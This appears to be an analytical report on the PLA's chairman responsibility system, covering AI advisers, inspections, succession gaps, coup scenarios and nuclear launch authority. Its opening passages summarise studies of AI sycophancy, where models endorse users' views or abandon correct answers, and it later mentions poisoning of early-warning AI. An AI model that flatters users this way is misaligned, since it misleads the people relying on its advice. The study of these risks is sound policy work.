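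In one widely cited study, models gave way to the user in 58.2 percent of cases, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. At that rate, a staff that asked a hundred such questions could still end up with wrong answers to about 15 that the model had first answered correctly.

Chinese models also flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models, including ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that they endorsed users' actions too readily, even when most human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. Flattery also made people more convinced that they were right and more trusting of the AI.

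But flattering advice does not always lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the opposite.

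Conlon and Schwardmann think users discounted the flattery and still learned something from the facts. A more flattering version of the chatbot brought people together less, but did not drive them further apart than people who had no chatbot. They also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, which on average flattered about as much as theirs. Newer models flattered no more than older ones.

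This should reassure commanders up to a point. Participants' choices moved closer together when the chatbot supplied more objective facts, but a PLA planning model may get many of its facts from the same officers who exaggerate. The participants also saw the chatbot's answers themselves, while Xi would more likely see a summary by the staff who asked the question, and they could leave out the objections.

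The PLA could test a model for flattery fairly easily. One officer could tell the model he favors an operation, and another could tell it he opposes the same one. If the model encourages both, its advice is worth little. *Digital yes-men*, Jonathan Kwik's study of military AI assistants, recommends better design and better user training, according to the Asser Institute's summary. Training could teach officers to ask neutral questions, though staff who know what Xi wants may find it hard to do so on his behalf.

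### How lies could come to light

AI may also expose lies that officers used to get away with. In December 2026 PLA Daily described a Rocket Force unit that had begun using an "AI examiner" in its fitness tests. The system uses cameras to count only correct pull-ups and to detect runners who take shortcuts. When a corporal disputed his score, an examiner replayed the video and showed him that he had not straightened his elbows.

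Human examiners work alongside the cameras and watch for details the equipment might miss, while other supervisors check that everyone behaves fairly. The unit also keeps the original video, which matters more than the automatic score because a superior who doubts a report can later check it against the footage.

The same approach could work for some parts of a readiness report, although readiness for war is much harder to score than pull-ups. A drone flying over the howitzers before the assessment might have spotted the freshly dug ground. Fuel records could show whether a brigade really drove the 300 kilometers it claims. The commander in the example tells the truth once inspectors catch more than a third of lies, or more than half if the penalty for bad news is 30. Independent sensors could plausibly catch that share of lies about anything they can detect.

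Cross-checks between people can help too. In September 2026 PLA Daily described a Rocket Force regiment that separates two soldiers who do the same job, so that one takes the test and the other examines him. The examiner probably knows his partner's weaknesses better than an outside inspector would, but he may also want to protect a friend, which is a reason to keep the video as well.

Inspections can also distort what reaches the chairman. A November 2026 article in PLA Daily described a secrecy inspection of a People's Armed Police unit in Qinghai. In a week, inspectors visited more than half of the unit's squadrons, where they listened to reports, checked ledgers and looked at storerooms. The headline was a call for officers to collect fewer "paper problems" and solve more real ones. An inspector whose superiors expect him to find faults can always find some in a ledger, but the chairman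 may learn little from them about whether the unit could fight.

AI will probably make it harder to lie about things that can be counted or photographed, but it will probably do less to improve judgments about morale, competence or loyalty. It could even make those judgments worse if leaders trust a score more than they would have trusted the officer who supplied the data.

### Losing a war and losing the army

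A misinformed chairman may start a war he cannot win, even if his control of the army is as strong as before. If every brigade exaggerates its readiness, Xi will overestimate all of them, but they will still take his orders. Anyone plotting against him would gain little from these exaggerations and might suffer from them too, since they would not know which units could do what they had promised.

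The fear that makes readiness reports unreliable may also make plots harder. Yang expects senior officers to worry about informants and to avoid frequent contact in case someone accuses them of forming a clique. This would hurt both joint operations and conspiracies, since both depend on officers talking to each other. A purge that creates this fear could therefore leave the PLA less able to fight and the chairman harder to remove.

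False information has to be selective to help a plotter seize control. He might hide the movement of one battalion, remove one general's name from a list of suspects, or convince Xi that a loyal commander is disloyal. Every other report could still be accurate, so Xi would need a second source outside the plotter's control more than better data on readiness.

False accusations are the hardest case. Nothing published shows that the PLA has software to screen officers for disloyalty, but suppose it did and screened 2,000 senior officers, 10 of whom were disloyal. If the software flagged 90 percent of the disloyal officers and 5 percent of the loyal ones, it would produce about 109 names, and only 9 of them would be disloyal. Xi could not investigate them all himself, so someone on his staff would choose which files he saw.

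That person could remove his rivals using genuine alerts and Xi's genuine signature. Enough such removals would amount to capture, though Xi might see them as a successful purge.

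## Who commands if the chairman is absent, incapacitated or disputed

The chairman responsibility system sends every major decision to one person, so it is tested hardest when he cannot make them. If Xi were unconscious or out of contact, or if somebody else also claimed to be chairman, officers would have to decide whose orders to follow. China has had periods when authority over the army was divided, but never under Xi's rules.

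### When the party leader did not command the army

Deng Xiaoping chaired the party's commission from 1981 until late 1989. Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang led the party in those years. Until 1987 the party charter required the commission's chairman to be a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The party then dropped the requirement, which, as Snape notes, let Deng stay on as chairman. The change also allowed Jiang Zemin to command the army from 2002 to 2004 while Hu Jintao led the party.

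Authority can also be divided during a leadership handover, because the party usually changes its commission in the autumn and the legislature does not elect the matching state commission until the following spring. Snape puts the gap at four to six months. Deng gave up the party chairmanship in November 1989 and the state one in March 1990. Jiang handed them to Hu in September 2004 and March 2005, and Hu handed them to Xi in November 2012 and March 2013. During each gap, the two commissions had different chairmen. The chairman responsibility system was written only into the text governing the state post, which the outgoing leader still held. Snape asks whether support could have gathered around the outgoing leader in a crisis, though as far as outsiders know, nobody tried to rally it.

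The 2017 amendment to the party constitution extended the chairman responsibility system to the party commission. On paper, each chairman now has overall responsibility for his own commission. If different people held the two posts, an officer would follow the party's chairman mainly because the party claims absolute leadership of the army.

The amendment did not restore the requirement, dropped in 1987, that the chairman sit on the Standing Committee, so the Central Committee could still choose someone from outside it. Doctrine is now the obstacle, because official writing on the chairman responsibility system treats it as normal for the party's general secretary to command the army. Snape describes this norm as all but institutionalized. The norm would guide an officer only while the party agreed on who its general secretary was.

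If Xi wins a fourth term at the 2027 congress, as observers widely expect, there will be no handover. If the party chose another chairman, Xi would probably still chair the state commission until March 2028.

### What the published rules provide

Xi's death would leave three posts empty, and the published rules for filling them differ. The Central Committee would elect a new general secretary. The vice president would become president under the constitution, but nobody would automatically become chairman of the commission.

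Article 93 of the constitution, which Mulvenon quotes, lists a chairman, vice chairmen and members for the state commission but does not provide for a vice chairman to take over. Under other articles, the full legislature elects the chairman. Its standing committee can choose the other members between sessions, but only from the chairman's nominations, so nobody could nominate them if the chairmanship were vacant. Under the party charter, the Central Committee decides the party commission's membership. The charter does not name a substitute for the chairman either.

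An illness would be harder to handle than a death because neither the constitution nor the charter specifies who decides that a living chairman can no longer do the job.

According to published accounts of the commission's work rules, Xi can delegate running a meeting to a vice chairman. The accounts mention no other task he can delegate, such as signing documents or approving troop movements.

A classified rule may well name a deputy, since an army with nuclear weapons presumably has some plan for the death of its commander. But if headquarters told a brigade commander that a secret rule had made a vice chairman acting chairman, he would have no way to check.

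### A commission of two

Mulvenon pointed out in 2022 that Article 93 sets no number of members and is worded loosely enough to allow a single vice chairman. The present commission is therefore probably lawful. If Xi could not act, it would consist of Zhang Shengmin alone, and no published rule specifies whether one man can hold a meeting.

One advantage of this is that nobody else on the commission could now dispute Zhang's claim to speak for it, whereas two vice chairmen might issue contradictory orders. But if Zhang were part of a plot, nobody on the commission could object, and if he died with Xi, the commission would have no members. Both could be killed in a war. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, notes that American and Israeli strikes on Iran decimated its top leadership within hours.

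Slow removals can also leave an officer who is under investigation next in line. Zhang Youxia formally remained the state commission's senior vice chairman for seven months after the investigation into him was announced. If Xi had fallen ill in May 2026, a rule that passed command to the senior vice chairman would have given it to Zhang.

To replace Xi as chairman of the party's military commission, the Politburo would have to convene the Central Committee, which would probably take days. The purges have also thinned out the Central Committee. Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline*, cites a calculation by Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute that 74 percent of members attended the October plenum, the lowest share since Mao's time. That plenum elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, giving the army a voice in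 a body that the purges had left without a serving officer.

### Sudden incapacity

The three cases that follow are inference. No published source describes how the PLA's command software checks who issued an order.

Suppose Xi has a stroke on the first evening of a crisis over Taiwan. An hour later, the Eastern Theater Command receives an order that Zhang Shengmin has signed on the chairman's behalf. The theater commander can confirm that the order came from the Joint Operations Command Center, ask his commissar about it, and find out whether the other theaters have received similar orders, but he cannot find out Xi's condition. Xi's doctors, bodyguards and personal staff know it, and the commission's General Office may have authority over many of them.

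Software would check a credential, probably a cryptographic key, and not its owner's health. If only Xi's key were valid for troop movements, the software would reject an order from Zhang but accept the same order if an aide signed it with Xi's key.

If nobody could cancel Xi's key, it would keep working after his death. But anyone with the power to cancel it could also cut off a healthy chairman's command of the machines.

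The designers could make the key expire unless Xi renewed it every 24 hours. Someone who stole it at a random moment would then have it for 12 hours on average. But Xi would lose command of the machines if he missed a renewal during surgery, and his staff could deliberately make him miss one.

### Two claimants to the chair

Suppose that in late 2027 a plenum names a new chairman of the Party commission, and Xi, who still chairs the state commission, says the vote was invalid. Both men telephone the theater commands. A commander can recognize their voices and read the plenum's communiqué, but he cannot tell whether the Politburo called the meeting properly. The 2017 amendment would not help him, because the two men disagree about who chairs which commission.

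A commander would probably try to learn what other commanders were doing, as Singh's theory of coups suggests. He might also look for signs of agreement among senior leaders, as some officers apparently did in 1989 when they expected three signatures on the martial law order.

An automated system would accept orders from anyone on its list of authorized people. During a handover that list might include both claimants, so the software would need a rule for contradictory orders. If it followed the latest order, each claimant would keep reissuing his own. If it stopped whenever two orders conflicted, either claimant could halt the unmanned forces by contradicting the other. Deleting one of the names would resolve the conflict, so the technician who could do that might have more influence over the machines than any general.

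### Staff acting for a chairman nobody can reach

Suppose Xi's plane loses contact for six hours while he is flying home from abroad. Duty officers at the Joint Operations Command Center extend a naval exercise in his name because he approved it last week and they are sure he would want it to continue. They may be acting in good faith. Two hours later, someone in the same room orders a brigade toward Beijing.

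To the brigade's commander, this second order looks like any other because it comes from the usual headquarters in the usual format. If he calls back to check, the people who sent it will answer. It would be better to bypass them, for instance by having his commissar call the Political Work Department, but even then he might learn only that nobody there had heard from Xi.

The software would probably accept both orders, since the staff had legitimate access. If Xi's approvals specified the unit, the place and the dates, the software could allow a longer exercise only if his approval covered one, and it would reject the march on Beijing. But the same limits would stop honest staff from responding to a surprise attack while Xi was flying.

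The table applies the three views of AI and capture to these cases.

| Case | Centralization protects the chairman | Control gathers in a few offices | Personal authority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden incapacity | Units stay where they are, and monitoring exposes any that move without approval | The people around Xi go on issuing orders with his key | Officers hesitate to obey Zhang and look for a leader they already respect |
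| Two claimants | Officers and software follow the party's chairman | The man whose name stays on the system's list wins | The man with stronger support among commanders wins, even without the office |
| Unreachable chairman | Software flags orders that Xi never approved | The orders go through, and Xi learns of them when he lands | Routine orders go through, but officers want to hear from Xi before doing anything drastic |

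The centralizing view is strongest in the third case, because everyone knows who the chairman is and the system can compare each order with what he approved. If two people claim to be chairman, the system has nothing reliable to compare orders with. The view that personal authority decides is hard to apply because Xi has kept other party leaders away from the army, so it is unclear whom officers would turn to. That view may be more useful for predicting a long delay than for predicting who would win.

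### Nuclear release

Waiting is probably the safest response to a doubtful order for a brigade outside Beijing, but a missile unit under nuclear attack may not survive the wait. Strategists distinguish negative control, which prevents the launch of weapons without authority, from positive control, which ensures they are launched when the leadership orders it. China has put negative control first since the 1960s, according to Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019).

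The chairman decides all major military matters, but Cunningham, citing a Chinese military book from 2015, writes that leaders on both the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize putting nuclear weapons on alert or using them. The legal framework is not public, so it is unknown whether the Standing Committee votes or whether Xi can speak for it. Xi is the only person on both bodies, so if he died, they would have no member in common.

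Cunningham describes a procedure with several stages:

1. In peacetime the Rocket Force keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, in a depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Missile units may receive them only after the commission and the Politburo raise the alert level.
2. There are three alert levels. At the second, missile units prepare to carry out a launch order. At the third, they are ready to do so.
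3. The order probably passes from the commission to the Joint Operations Command Center, Rocket Force headquarters and a missile base, and then down to a launch company. Rocket Force headquarters can also use an automated network to skip levels and reach the company directly.
4. If communications fail, officers can carry the order to the missile unit in person.

Chinese military texts document the separate command of the missile force, the alert levels and the ability to skip levels of command. Cunningham infers the exact route of a launch order and the existence of technical locks on the weapons. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such locks in the 1990s and did not get it, so China probably developed its own, perhaps with Russian assistance. Cunningham found no evidence that leaders have authorized anyone in advance to launch if the leaders are killed.

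While the warheads are in the depot, a forged launch order would achieve little. A plotter would first have to raise the alert level, persuade depot staff to release the warheads and move them across the country, and many people would notice. This protection works even if the plotter has every cryptographic key, but skipping levels of command weakens it at the end of the process, because fewer officers see the order and can object.

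Yuan reports that China has been rapidly expanding its arsenal and modernizing its nuclear command system since Cunningham wrote in 2019, so some missiles may now have their warheads fitted in peacetime. Submarines are a particular problem because nobody can deliver an order by hand to a submerged boat. Leaders have to decide whether submarines should carry armed missiles on patrol, and what their crews should do if they lose contact with Beijing.

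Strict control could also leave nobody able to order retaliation. Suppose each person with launch authority independently has a 30 percent chance of being dead or unreachable after an attack, and a 2 percent chance of giving a rogue order that the rest of the leadership would reject. These figures are invented.

| Who must approve a launch | Chance that nobody can order retaliation | Chance of a rogue launch order |
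|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 2% |
| Both of two people | 51% | 0.04% |
| Any one of three people | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three people | 21.6% | 0.12% |

Requiring any two of three people is better in both respects than relying on one person. The commission cannot currently supply three people, so at least one would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the Standing Committee. Xi would also have to accept that the other two could launch without him. Leaders sheltering in the same bunker might die together. That would make every arrangement with more than one person less reliable than the table suggests, except the one that requires both of two people.

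Lin Biao ordered the only known alert of China's nuclear forces while Mao, who had chosen him as successor, chaired the commission. On October 17, 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Lin put the PLA on alert and dispersed China's leaders around the country. One history that Cunningham cites says his "No. 1 Order" explicitly included the missile force, though its missiles could not reach a Soviet city. She adds that very little reliable information exists about what Lin intended. The episode shows that a deputy could put the whole army on alert, and that an alert can separate the leaders who would need to check with one another.

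### AI in nuclear command

In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, Kania (2024) examined how the PLA might use AI and other new technologies for early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications. She thinks some of these uses could be stabilizing because they might give China more confidence in its nuclear command system. Leaders who trust that warnings will reach them and that their orders will get through have less reason to delegate launch authority in advance.

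Yuan found little public information about how far China has put AI into its nuclear forces, but the debate among Chinese analysts is easier to follow. They still have fairly low trust in AI and insist on human intervention in nuclear command. They worry that a system could make errors nobody can explain, and that leaders would have too little time to question them. They also worry that an enemy could contaminate the training data so that the system misidentifies what it detects.

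The same analysts fear that AI could help the United States find China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, which would give China a reason to launch faster, before an attack destroyed them. Some PLA publications have discussed launching on warning, meaning after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Other Chinese strategists object that this leaves little room for a false alarm, or that it may conflict with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Yuan finds that Chinese experts, on the whole, see no clear sign that nuclear powers intend to apply AI to the weapons themselves, and expect strategic stability to hold.

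This debate is about enemies and accidents, but an insider could exploit the same weaknesses. If the warning system reported an attack while Xi was out of contact, his staff would have minutes to decide whether to act in his name. A plotter who had tampered with the system could time a false alarm for when Xi was out of contact. Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not say which humans, so an order from Xi's staff would satisfy it.
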